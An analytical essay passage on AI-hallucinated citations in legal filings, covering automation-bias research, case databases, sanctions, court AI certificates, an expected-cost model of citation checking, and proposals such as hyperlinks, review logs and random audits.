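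A reviewer of AI output often answers to two audiences. A lawyer who tries to please the judge will check the citations, because the judge wants real ones, but the lawyer's employer may want the brief filed by five o'clock. *Mata* also fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding about commitment, since Schwartz and LoDuca kept defending the fake cases for weeks after the opponent and the judge had challenged them. A duty to explain would probably have helped more before the first filing than after it.

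Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick applied the idea to automation bias. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not point it out, from commission errors, in which a person follows the aid even though other available information contradicts it. Schwartz made a commission error when he relied on *Varghese* after failing to find it in a database. A lawyer who overlooks an unfavorable precedent because the chatbot did not mention it makes an omission error.

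In a 2000 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. In *Automation Bias*, the same group had professional pilots of aircraft with computerized displays fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes went wrong. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

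The researchers found that last pattern only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Still, the pilots resemble the American audit partners. Professionals who already have a lot to lose may not respond to an added formal reminder. Lawyers have less at stake than pilots, but they too had professional duties and faced penalties before AI certificates existed.

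### Can a willing reviewer find the errors?

LoDuca did not look at the cases, while Doyle looked at her screenshots but did not notice that nothing in them supported the statement about the Taylors' equity. A signature, an oath or the prospect of awkward questions may persuade reviewers to look, but it does not give them the knowledge to recognize a mistake.

Recent experiments suggest that this knowledge matters a great deal. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) cites a study of consultants who worked on a task beyond the AI model's abilities. Those who used the AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The paper also cites an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI business mentor. High performers did better with it and low performers did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but their results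 differed because of which advice they chose to follow.

Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a named teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students saw them. The assistant compared definitions with the lecture slides, made sure the source documents supported the quiz answers, and had the software redo anything vague or wrong. The first drafts were not fit to release, so a willing reviewer who knew the subject found things to correct.

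Students with access to the materials scored 2.34 marks higher out of 50 than the researchers would otherwise have expected. But no group received the unchecked drafts, so the study can't separate the effect of the checking from the effect of having extra materials. The conditions for checking were also unusually good, because the AI system worked only from the course's own documents and the assistant had all of them at hand, whereas a lawyer checking a chatbot's brief has to find the sources first.

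A diligent reviewer can also check the wrong thing. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, discuss mathematical proofs that AI systems translate into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The computer confirms that the translated statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement the mathematician made. A translation can change "odd" to "prime" and still pass. Similarly, a reviewer may confirm that a court decision cited in a brief exists without checking that the brief describes it correctly.

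Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Dang and Nguyen cite earlier research finding that people grow more complacent about a decision aid the more reliable it seems. But experience is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a lawyer has checked 500 AI-generated citations, in 25 briefs of 20 each, and all were genuine. By the usual statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, about one brief in nine would contain a fake citation.

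Spot checks are less likely to catch a fake citation when fakes are rare, even if the reviewer stays alert. If six of a brief's 20 citations are fake and a lawyer checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is 87 percent. If only one is fake, the chance falls to 25 percent.

Better AI can improve filings even if reviewers get worse. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 citations are wrong and that reviewers miss a tenth of the errors. They catch 450 and leave 50. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent and complacent reviewers miss half the errors, they catch 25 and leave 25. Fewer errors reach the court, but the reviewers contribute far less. At five minutes per citation, the reviewing time per error caught rises from just under two hours to more than 33. A lawyer who has spent that long finding nothing will be tempted to sign the next certificate without checking.

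## What has happened in AI-assisted filings since 2023?

Courts around the world had dealt with AI-generated errors in 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem.

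| Date of decision | Cases worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2026 | 944 |
| January to March 2026 | 462 |
| April to June 2026 | 435 |
| July to September 2026 | 376 |
| October 1 to November 23, 2026 | 117 |

About 60 percent of the cases are from 2026, but the quarterly number has been falling since the spring. Charlotin told Robert he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered."

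### Who is in the database

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, when it had 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68 percent) were from the United States. That share partly reflects how easily Charlotin can get American court records, so it doesn't reliably show which country's lawyers are most careless.

Self-represented litigants were responsible for 885 of the American cases (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already in 2026.

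According to its own page, Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions that do more than mention AI in passing, and in which the court or tribunal concluded, or at least suggested, that one side had used hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and he calls this a judgment call. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

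The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also leaves out AI-assisted filings that were correct, so nobody can use it to work out an error rate. Charlotin includes some cases that ended in a warning rather than a sanction.

Many of the errors are subtler than an invented case. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 933 of the 2,203 cases then in the database, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

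### Is the fall real?

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating." The first quarter has had the most cases of the year so far. The third quarter had 19 percent fewer cases than the first, and at the pace of October and November, the fourth would have about 200.

Some of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total on May 17 was 1,455, and he added 879 cases over the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 700 of these were decided after May 17, and the other 175 or so were older decisions he had missed. He has had the least time to find decisions from the latest quarters, so the figure for October and November is the least reliable.

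British figures don't show a fall either. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected UK cases. His *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 as of September 3, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 as of October 28. But Lee may also have been adding older decisions, and 24 more cases are too few to set against a worldwide trend.

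I think the worldwide fall is probably real, though smaller than it looks. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools and, according to Henderson, also to greater awareness of hallucinations.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models cite cases more accurately. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

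The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover the models people used for most of 2026. TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian report on a Stanford study, says the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist. If that holds for court decisions too, it supports Charlotin's explanation.

Model quality can't explain the whole history, however. The rate of fake citations fell by about 95 percent between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o, yet American cases involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold the following year, probably because many more lawyers had started using AI. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of lawyers at private firms in the US said they used generative AI at work.

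### Did certificates cause the fall?

The timing is little evidence that certificates work. Judges issued the first orders requiring them in 2023, well before the steep rise in cases involving American lawyers. The orders were clearly not enough to hold the national total down, but that doesn't prove they failed, because most courts had none and AI use was growing fast.

The broadest rules came too late to have started the decline. Florida's rule took effect two weeks before the second quarter ended, Connecticut's courts acted the same month, and the Tenth Circuit's rule has not yet taken effect.

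Decisions also lag behind filings. In the Connecticut federal case *Barteca Holdings v. Tacobarn Newtown*, the judge questioned a lawyer about his citations on June 25, 2026 and ruled on August 4. Charlotin would count that as a third-quarter case, though the lawyer filed the brief in the second quarter or earlier. So the lower number of decisions between April and June partly reflects filings from the winter.

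Certificates may still have contributed by raising the awareness that Charlotin mentions. A lawyer who has to sign a warning about fake citations in one court may start checking citations in every court. But news reports, training courses and large fines spread the same warning.

### What the penalties have been

Most penalties are modest. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1. The median of those was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. Judges imposed a professional sanction in 116 cases. The dollar figures mix fines with awards of the opponent's legal fees, and some entries are incomplete.

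The median is similar to the typical fee award in the Federal Judicial Center's study of the late 1980s, although prices have more than doubled since. Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* reports that the court in *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025) thought reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter lawyers.

A few lawyers have paid far more. The largest figure in Vaquill's count is $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The lawyer had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the judge called this a coverup. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The judges did not expressly find that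 the lawyers had used AI, but they said that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from.

*Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) describes a moderate penalty of $10,500 for a New York lawyer and his firm. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports a case in which a lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in fees and the judge recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

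Some of the heaviest penalties don't involve money. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), former federal prosecutor Rudy Renfer received only a public reprimand for a brief with invented quotations. The judge wrote that Renfer deserved a harsher penalty but had already suffered professionally.

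In February 2026, a client lost a New York case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, without a decision on the merits when Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment. According to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), she did so because the lawyer kept filing false citations after he had every reason to stop. In October, Law360 reported an order to pay nearly $39,000 in a New York case that had ended in case-terminating sanctions, apparently the same case.

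The penalty depends heavily on how a lawyer responds after being caught. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. Leniency for candor is sensible, since a prompt confession saves everyone time, but it also means that part of the penalty is for the cover-up. A lawyer who files unread citations and plans to apologize if anyone notices therefore risks a smaller penalty than one would expect from the headlines.

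### When the signer relied on a colleague

Many courts require out-of-town lawyers to work with local counsel, a lawyer licensed there who often signs papers that others have written. LoDuca had a similar role in *Mata*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

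A senior lawyer from New York asked her local co-counsel to sign and file a memorandum that neither had checked. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that both had violated their duties. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that the New York lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and that her co-counsel had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

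In both cases, the local lawyer committed a violation by signing but was not fined. That may be fair, but it makes the signature a weaker safeguard, because local counsel who expect leniency when a brief arrives late have less reason to refuse to sign it.

### Who raises the problem

Rodriguez reports that judges generally start the sanctions proceedings themselves, unlike in the 1980s. Nobody seems to have published the exact share of AI cases in which they do, and the fields Vaquill lists for Charlotin's database don't include who raised the matter.

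Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake citations and that judges sometimes discover them. In a foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the bank's lawyer noticed six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The side that filed the brief called them formatting errors and filed more, for a total of 23 fake citations. Opponents have good reason to look up a case that hurts them. Fake citations are more likely to go unnoticed if both sides cite carelessly or one side has no lawyer.

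### Signed certificates that were false

In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, two lawyers signed AI certificates and still filed fake citations. Lawyers who sign the certificate in western North Carolina's federal trial court certify that no AI was used for research except the tools built into a few standard legal databases, and that a lawyer, or a paralegal working at a lawyer's direction, has checked every statement and citation.

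Fred DeVore and Rob Wilder signed these certificates for five documents. Reason's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI-Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely Satisfy Judge* reproduces the judge's later ruling and the lawyers' account. DeVore had asked two experts for advice on a brief, and they sent him several persuasive paragraphs with quotations and citations, which he pasted in without checking. Wilder took quotations from a commercial legal research program and wrote that he "checked the cases but not the quotes."

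The certificates did not help anyone find the errors. The university's lawyers pointed out some of them in their own papers, and the chief judge then reviewed the filings and ordered the two lawyers to explain themselves. His order in *Doe v. UNC* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2025) lists six kinds of misconduct, including nonexistent cases, invented quotations and missing page references, but does not list the false certificates.

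At the hearing the lawyers apologized and offered to write an article for the state bar journal as a warning to others. The article appeared in the summer of 2026 and disappointed the judge, who thought it played down their mistakes. In it, DeVore wrote that he had truthfully certified that he had not used AI to write the brief. The judge replied that DeVore had certified something different, and that the actual certificate was untrue. He still ended the proceedings without a fine or other formal sanction, because both lawyers had long and exemplary records and he believed they were sorry.

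DeVore got this certificate's contents wrong when writing about it for publication. He may have been simplifying for readers, but it looks as though he had signed the form without taking in what it said.

*Doe* also tests the argument that a specific promise is easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable inquiry. The promise made the falsehood easy to prove, but the judge didn't need it. He applied the ordinary Rule 11 standard, writing that an inquiry without checking quotations is "never reasonable under the circumstances." He also found that the certificate was false, but gave no sign that this increased the penalty.

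The same court was equally lenient with a lawyer who forgot to file a certificate. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) describes *Smith v. Polk County*, in which the lawyer filed invented quotations. She said she ran her briefs through a LexisNexis program and fixed whatever looked "alarming." The judge held that this was no substitute for a check by a lawyer or paralegal and found her explanation well short of what he expected. He did not sanction her, but warned that similar errors would lead to sanctions.

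Berman also describes *Barteca*, in which a lawyer wrote his brief himself, used several AI tools to improve it, and looked up every case in Lexis, but did not properly check quotations and page numbers. He was candid about all this. The judge still ordered him to pay $3,500 and referred him to the grievance committee, relying on Rule 11 alone. He had done some real checking, yet he fared worse than the two lawyers who had signed false AI certificates. The contrast suggests that the judge matters more than the certificate. It doesn't show that certificates make courts more lenient, because different judges decided the cases.

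Courts also disagree about how to treat missing certificates. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) compares rulings from Georgia and North Carolina on self-represented plaintiffs who left them out. One judge struck the plaintiff's motion for summary judgment. The other said AI disclosure was a shield for the court, not a sword, and refused to strike anything.

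Some judges now use certificates as a penalty. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required the lawyers' firm to certify its filings for two years. In a Colorado case listed in *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended certificates on future filings by two self-represented plaintiffs who had cited fake cases. This penalty targets people with a record of careless filing, who might be watched more closely afterwards, but nobody has reported whether it changes what they do.

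Nobody has counted false AI certificates either. *Doe* shows that a signed certificate can accompany fake citations, but we can't infer from one case how many other lawyers in western North Carolina found an error because they had to sign.

### Why counting cases can't settle the question

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mixture of court orders and sanctions has done little to stop fake citations. It would be just as easy to point to the recent fall and argue the opposite. Neither argument works, because the number of cases depends on several things besides checking:

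N = F × a × h × (1 − c) × d

N is the number of cases in the database, F is the number of filings, and a is the share of filings prepared with AI. h is the chance that an AI-assisted draft contains a fake citation, c is the chance that the filer catches and removes the fakes, and d is the chance that a court notices the remaining fakes and writes about them. A certificate is supposed to raise c.

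The number of cases in the database can rise even when people are checking more and fewer fakes are reaching the court. Suppose there are 100,000 filings in a year. People use AI for 20 percent of them, and 10 percent of those drafts contain a fake citation, so there are 2,000 bad drafts. If filers fix 80 percent of these, 400 reach the court, and if the court notices half, the database gains 200 cases. A year later, AI use has doubled to 40 percent, but the models are better and only 6 percent of drafts contain a fake, so there are 2,400 bad drafts. Filers now fix 85 percent, so 360 reach the court. Judges are more alert and notice 75 percent, so the database gains 270 cases, 35 percent more than the year before.

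The count can also fall without anyone checking more, if models improve and everything else stays the same. A certificate can also change a, by discouraging people from using AI, or d, by prompting judges to look harder. A court that adopts one could therefore report more cases because it started looking for them.

A better official count would help only a little. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would fill gaps in Charlotin's database but still miss the fabrications that nobody caught.

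### A study that could measure the effect

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of courts with and without certificates. Such a comparison is possible because courts have adopted certificates at different times and a few judges have withdrawn their orders. Ropes & Gray's tracker could supply many of the dates.

Researchers would have to check a large sample of all filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Yian Yin and colleagues did something similar for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026). They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. They also found that moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors, which a count of caught cases could not have shown.

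The main measure would be the share of filings that cite at least one nonexistent case. Researchers would compare how this share changed in courts that adopted a certificate with how it changed over the same months in courts that had not yet adopted one. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in the first group and from 0.7 to 0.5 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The rest of the fall would be due to things that affected both groups, such as better models.

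Some federal districts offer an even better comparison, because only some of their judges require a certificate. Where the court assigns cases to judges at random, cases with and without the requirement should otherwise be alike.

| Problem | How the study could deal with it |
| --- | --- |
| AI models improve over time | Compare courts in the same months |
| Some judges look harder for fakes | Check all filings with the same software, whether or not the judge noticed anything |
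| Lawyers and self-represented litigants use different tools and databases | Report separate results for each group |
| Courts adopt certificates after a run of bad filings, which might have ended anyway | Check that the groups had similar trends beforehand; leave out the filings that prompted the rule |
| Lawyers carry the habit of checking into other courts | Look separately at lawyers who rarely appear in courts with certificates |
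| Certificates discourage AI use | Include all filings, and survey lawyers about their use of AI |
| People made citation errors before AI | Measure the error rate in filings from before late 2022 |

Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360 that lawyers had often cited cases to her that didn't support their arguments. Liu and colleagues' software also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers wrote before they had language models.

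Automated checking is good enough for part of the job. Liu and colleagues' best system, which let GPT-5 search legal databases, reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched case names. It found 84.4 percent of the planted mistakes across all types of error, but its overall score implies that more than half of its alarms were false. Newer models probably do better, but people would still have to confirm the alarms. A program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of good citations would raise about 4,000 false alarms in 20,000 briefs with 20 citations each.

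Deciding whether a real case supports an argument is harder. Demir gave models excerpts from court opinions that were missing the description of a cited case, and asked them to choose the right description or say that none fit. When none fit, the most cautious model chose one anyway 30 percent of the time. It also said that none fit for 26 percent of the items that did have a right answer. For this type of error, researchers would do better to have lawyers read a random sample of citations without knowing which court they came from.

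The study would have to be large, because fake citations are rare. If one brief in 200 contained a nonexistent case and certificates cut that in half, researchers would need about 9,400 briefs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because the same lawyers file many briefs.

The Tenth Circuit's rule is a good one to test because researchers can still collect filings from before it takes effect and compare the court with other federal appeals courts. They can also test Florida's rule, because it covers the state courts but not the federal courts in the same cities, where many of the same lawyers work.

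## What makes a certificate lead to real checking?

Until researchers run such a study, courts have to design certificates by reasoning about the choice that a signer faces. A lawyer with a finished brief can spend two hours looking up its citations, or file it and hope that they are right. In purely financial terms, checking pays when

k < e × d × s

- k is the cost of the check, which is mostly the signer's time.
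- e is the chance that the work contains an error that the check would find.
- d is the chance that somebody else discovers the error if the signer leaves it in.
- s is the loss that follows discovery, including penalties, unpaid hours of explanation and lost clients.

The right-hand side is the average loss from filing without a check. With a 10 percent chance of an error, a 50 percent chance of discovery and a $10,000 loss if the error is discovered, the average loss is $500, so a check that costs less than $500 is worth doing.

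The inequality adapts an economic model of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. He wrote the expected benefit of an offense as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the offender's gain, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the expected benefit is Y − pf.

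A lawyer who skips the check saves the time it would have taken, so Y is k, and the punishment f is s. Unlike a burglar, who knows he has committed a burglary, a lawyer who hasn't checked a brief doesn't know whether it contains an error, so the chance of punishment is e × d.

Few lawyers make this calculation, and many check because of professional pride. Those who do weigh the risk can only use their own beliefs about it. LoDuca did not suspect the cases cited in *Mata*, so he would have put e at zero.

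### A complaint from the 1980s

Suppose that a lawyer in 1987 charges $100 an hour and is about to file a complaint with a doubtful legal theory. Assume the following:

- Ten hours of research would settle whether the theory has any support, at a cost of $1,000.
- There is a 20 percent chance that the research would show the theory to be groundless.
- If the lawyer files a groundless theory, there is a 15 percent chance that a judge will find a violation and impose a sanction.
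- The sanction would cost the lawyer $5,000, about half of it in the opponent's legal fees and the rest in time and embarrassment.

The average loss from skipping the research is 0.20 × 0.15 × $5,000, or $150, so the threat of sanctions does not justify $1,000 of work. The sanction would have to exceed about $33,000 to justify it.

Fear of losing the case is a stronger motive than fear of sanctions. If the lawyer is working for a share of the winnings, a groundless claim might waste 40 hours before a judge dismisses it. With an 80 percent chance of dismissal, the average loss is 0.20 × 0.80 × $4,000, or $640, more than four times the average loss from sanctions. The two total $790, which is not quite enough to justify the research, but would be if the lawyer's theory were somewhat weaker. A lawyer who bills by the hour has less to fear, because the client pays for the wasted 40 hours.

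### A brief with 30 AI-drafted citations

Now suppose that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour has a brief with 30 citations from a chatbot. Assume the following:

- Finding each decision in a database takes four minutes, so checking that they all exist takes two hours and costs $600.
- Each citation has a 1 percent chance of being fake, independently of the others. The chance that the brief contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.
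- There is a 50 percent chance that the opponent or the judge will discover a fake.
- Discovery would cost the lawyer $10,000, made up of a $3,000 fine, which is typical of recent American cases, and $7,000 in unpaid work and lost business.

The average loss is 0.26 × 0.50 × $10,000, or $1,300, more than twice the cost of checking. The 50 percent chance of discovery is a guess, since nobody knows how many fakes escape notice. But in this example, checking pays as long as that chance is above 23 percent.

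The chance of discovery is also the biggest difference between the two examples. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited decision exists, and two people who check will nearly always agree. To call an argument groundless, a judge has to decide that no competent lawyer would have thought it worth making, and judges often disagree about that. A fake citation also stays in the public record, where someone may check it with better software years later.

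Better models reduce e, which weakens the motive to check. The table keeps the other assumptions and adds a second option, a software check that takes ten minutes of the lawyer's time and costs $50.

| Chance that a citation is fake | Chance of at least one fake in 30 | Average loss from not checking | Does a $600 check by hand pay? | Does a $50 software check pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
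| 1 in 100 | 26% | $1,300 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | $148 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | $15 | No | No |

Checking citations by hand is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about one in 235 is fake. The ChatGPT versions that Liu and colleagues tested all fabricated citations more often than that, but the newest models may do so less often. Naito reports that people check less when errors are rare, as the formula predicts.

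It may be reasonable for lawyers to check less when fake citations are rare. If one citation in 1,000 is fake, they would have to check about 34 briefs to find one with a fake citation, at a cost of some $20,000. Making checks cheaper is a better response than raising the fine.

### Which term does a certificate change?

A lawyer who files in federal court has already promised a reasonable inquiry, so adding a bare signature may change none of the four terms. It does not reduce the work of checking or make the opponent more watchful, and the judge could already punish a fake citation.

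Specific wording can change what the signer believes about e. This was one purpose of the New York model rule, under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted paper certifies that they have reviewed it for fabricated material. The New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), wanted to make filers aware that AI programs tend to invent things. It did not expect them to misunderstand their duty to review their papers or to avoid it deliberately. In the example, a lawyer who learns of this tendency goes from seeing no risk to seeing an average loss of $1,300. But lawyers can learn this only once, and by now most have heard the warning.

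A certificate's wording can also extend what the signer promises. A standing order in Jacksonville, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida), requires filers who used AI for drafting to certify that all citations are real and "accurately reflect the contents of such authority." Such a certificate is easy to prove false, which may increase s. The wording also increases k, because somebody must now read the decisions as well as look them up.

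Naming the checker on the certificate can make the person responsible for checking also bear the risk of skipping it. If a junior lawyer is supposed to check the citations but a partner signs, the junior saves time by skipping the work and the partner takes the blame. The junior has more reason to do the work if the certificate names him or her. This helps less when the employer allows too little time for checking, as the companies behind the mass-produced foreclosure affidavits did.

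A separate penalty increases s only if judges use it. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* describes *Allen v. Amazon*, in which a self-represented plaintiff in Texas did not disclose his use of AI, although a local rule required it. Amazon asked the judge to strike his motion. The plaintiff did not dispute that he had used AI and failed to disclose it, but the judge declined to sanction him. The Tenth Circuit's new penalties could be much harsher, but losing an argument or an appeal hurts the client first, and the client usually can't check the citations. The lawyer may suffer only later, if the client leaves or sues.

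A certificate may be more effective when a judge imposes it on someone who has already been careless. In *Hill v. Oklahoma County Criminal Justice* (2025), a judge ordered a lawyer to disclose any AI use in all future pleadings, certify that he had checked the AI-drafted parts, pay the defendants' costs for a hearing, and take at least three hours of training. His future opponents now have a good reason to look up his citations, which increases d.

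In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the loss. Many judges think the chance matters more, and Becker quotes one, Lord Shawness, who wrote that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." Becker showed that, in his model, this is true of people who like taking risks. But he also argued that, because catching offenders costs money, society can save by catching very few and punishing them severely if offenders are indifferent to risk.

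That reasoning does not suit fake citations, because software has made them easy to detect. Judges have also often been reluctant to impose even moderate penalties on careless lawyers who acted in good faith. So it makes more sense for courts to increase the chance of discovery than the fines.

### Designs that leave evidence

A signature leaves no trace of how much the signer checked. Several designs would add one.

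| Design | Evidence it creates | Who bears most of the cost | Existing user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links to authorities | Where to find each authority | Filer | New York's Commercial Division, if the judge requires them |
| Copies of authorities | The text of each authority | Filer | Judges who already suspect a fake |
| AI records | What the filer asked the AI system | Filer | Magistrate Judge Kang |
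| Review log | Who checked each authority, and how | Filer | Judge Broderick, in a brief form |
| Random audit | An outsider's check of a sample | Court | The US audit regulator, for company audits |
| Automated check | A list of citations missing from a database | Court | Lawyers and software developers |

In *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (National Law Review, 2025), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University, writes that AI certificates "change paperwork, not practice." He proposes a model rule that would require every citation in an electronic filing to have a working link to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tries to link to a fake case will fail to find it and so discover the error before filing. The links also save the judge and the opponent time, which makes them more likely to check the citations.

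The idea has a precedent in the Commercial Division, the part of New York's state courts that hears business disputes. The division has required links to other documents in the same case since 2020, and its judges may also require links to legal authorities.

Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports several objections to requiring links. Tyler Maulsby, who represented Schwartz in *Mata*, said that an AI system can invent a link as easily as a case. He added that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, and lawyers still file fake citations because they don't open them. He also worried about the burden on small firms. Daniel Ho of Stanford said that many links would lead to expensive databases that not every lawyer can use.

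Roberts's rule deals with some of these problems by exempting self-represented litigants, unless the court orders otherwise, and lawyers who certify in good faith that the links would be an undue burden. But eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) notes that this leaves out a large share of the people who file fakes. The exemption for lawyers also relies on another certificate, which a lawyer in a hurry might be tempted to sign.

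Another proposal, from Ryan Walter in a June 2026 National Law Review article, would require filers to submit a folder with a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would reject any brief with a citation that has no matching case in the folder. He thinks this would be a small burden, since lawyers can save each case as they read it. He argues that a hallucinated case could never pass because it has no text to submit.

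*Mata* shows that requiring lawyers to file copies of the decisions they cite doesn't ensure that the decisions are real. When Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies, LoDuca filed text that ChatGPT had made up. A system that only looked for a matching document could have accepted most of it. To be certain that the copies were real, the court would have to compare each one with an independent database, and then it might as well look up the citations there and not require copies.

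Magistrate Judge Kang's July 2023 order creates a different kind of evidence by requiring anyone who uses AI to draft a filing to say so and keep records that identify the AI-drafted parts. They must also be able to show, if he asks, that they complied, for instance by keeping all the prompts they typed into outside AI tools. Keeping a chat history takes almost no effort, but sorting through it later and deciding what the court may see could take hours.

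The main objection is confidentiality. A lawyer's prompts may include the client's secrets, doubts about a witness or a list of weaknesses in the case. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) warned that AI orders may infringe on lawyers' work product. Kang's order reduces the risk by letting the lawyer keep the records until Kang asks for them, and a judge could also read them privately. But prompts are the wrong evidence for whether a lawyer checked the output. They show how the lawyer used the AI system, and the lawyer may have checked the results somewhere else or not at all.

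A review log would record the checking itself. For each citation, the reviewer could note the database used, the date, and the sentence in the decision that supports the brief's argument. The log would reveal little about strategy, because the citations are already in the brief. Broderick's form includes a simple version of this log, with blank lines for the steps taken to verify authorities.

Such records are rare elsewhere too. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) finds that academic publishers' AI policies seldom specify whether authors have kept prompts, logs or records of human review. Eigner and colleagues propose a report for AI-generated research, recording which decisions a person made and which the AI system made. They also propose restating each test in plain words and comparing it with the original claim.

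Copying out the supporting sentence does something similar for a legal citation. Doing this without reading the source is harder than ticking a box without reading it. But at three minutes for each of 30 citations, the log adds $450 to the cost of the brief. A careless lawyer could also ask a chatbot to fill in the log, and a judge who never reads the logs wouldn't notice.

Random audits would give people a reason to keep honest logs. A court could pick 5 percent of briefs at random, check every citation and ask for the log if something looked wrong. Lawyers would then know before filing that somebody might ask how they had checked. Accountability works best when people know this in advance, according to Lerner and Tetlock. No court appears to run such audits routinely, but the American audit regulator inspects a selection of accounting firms' work.

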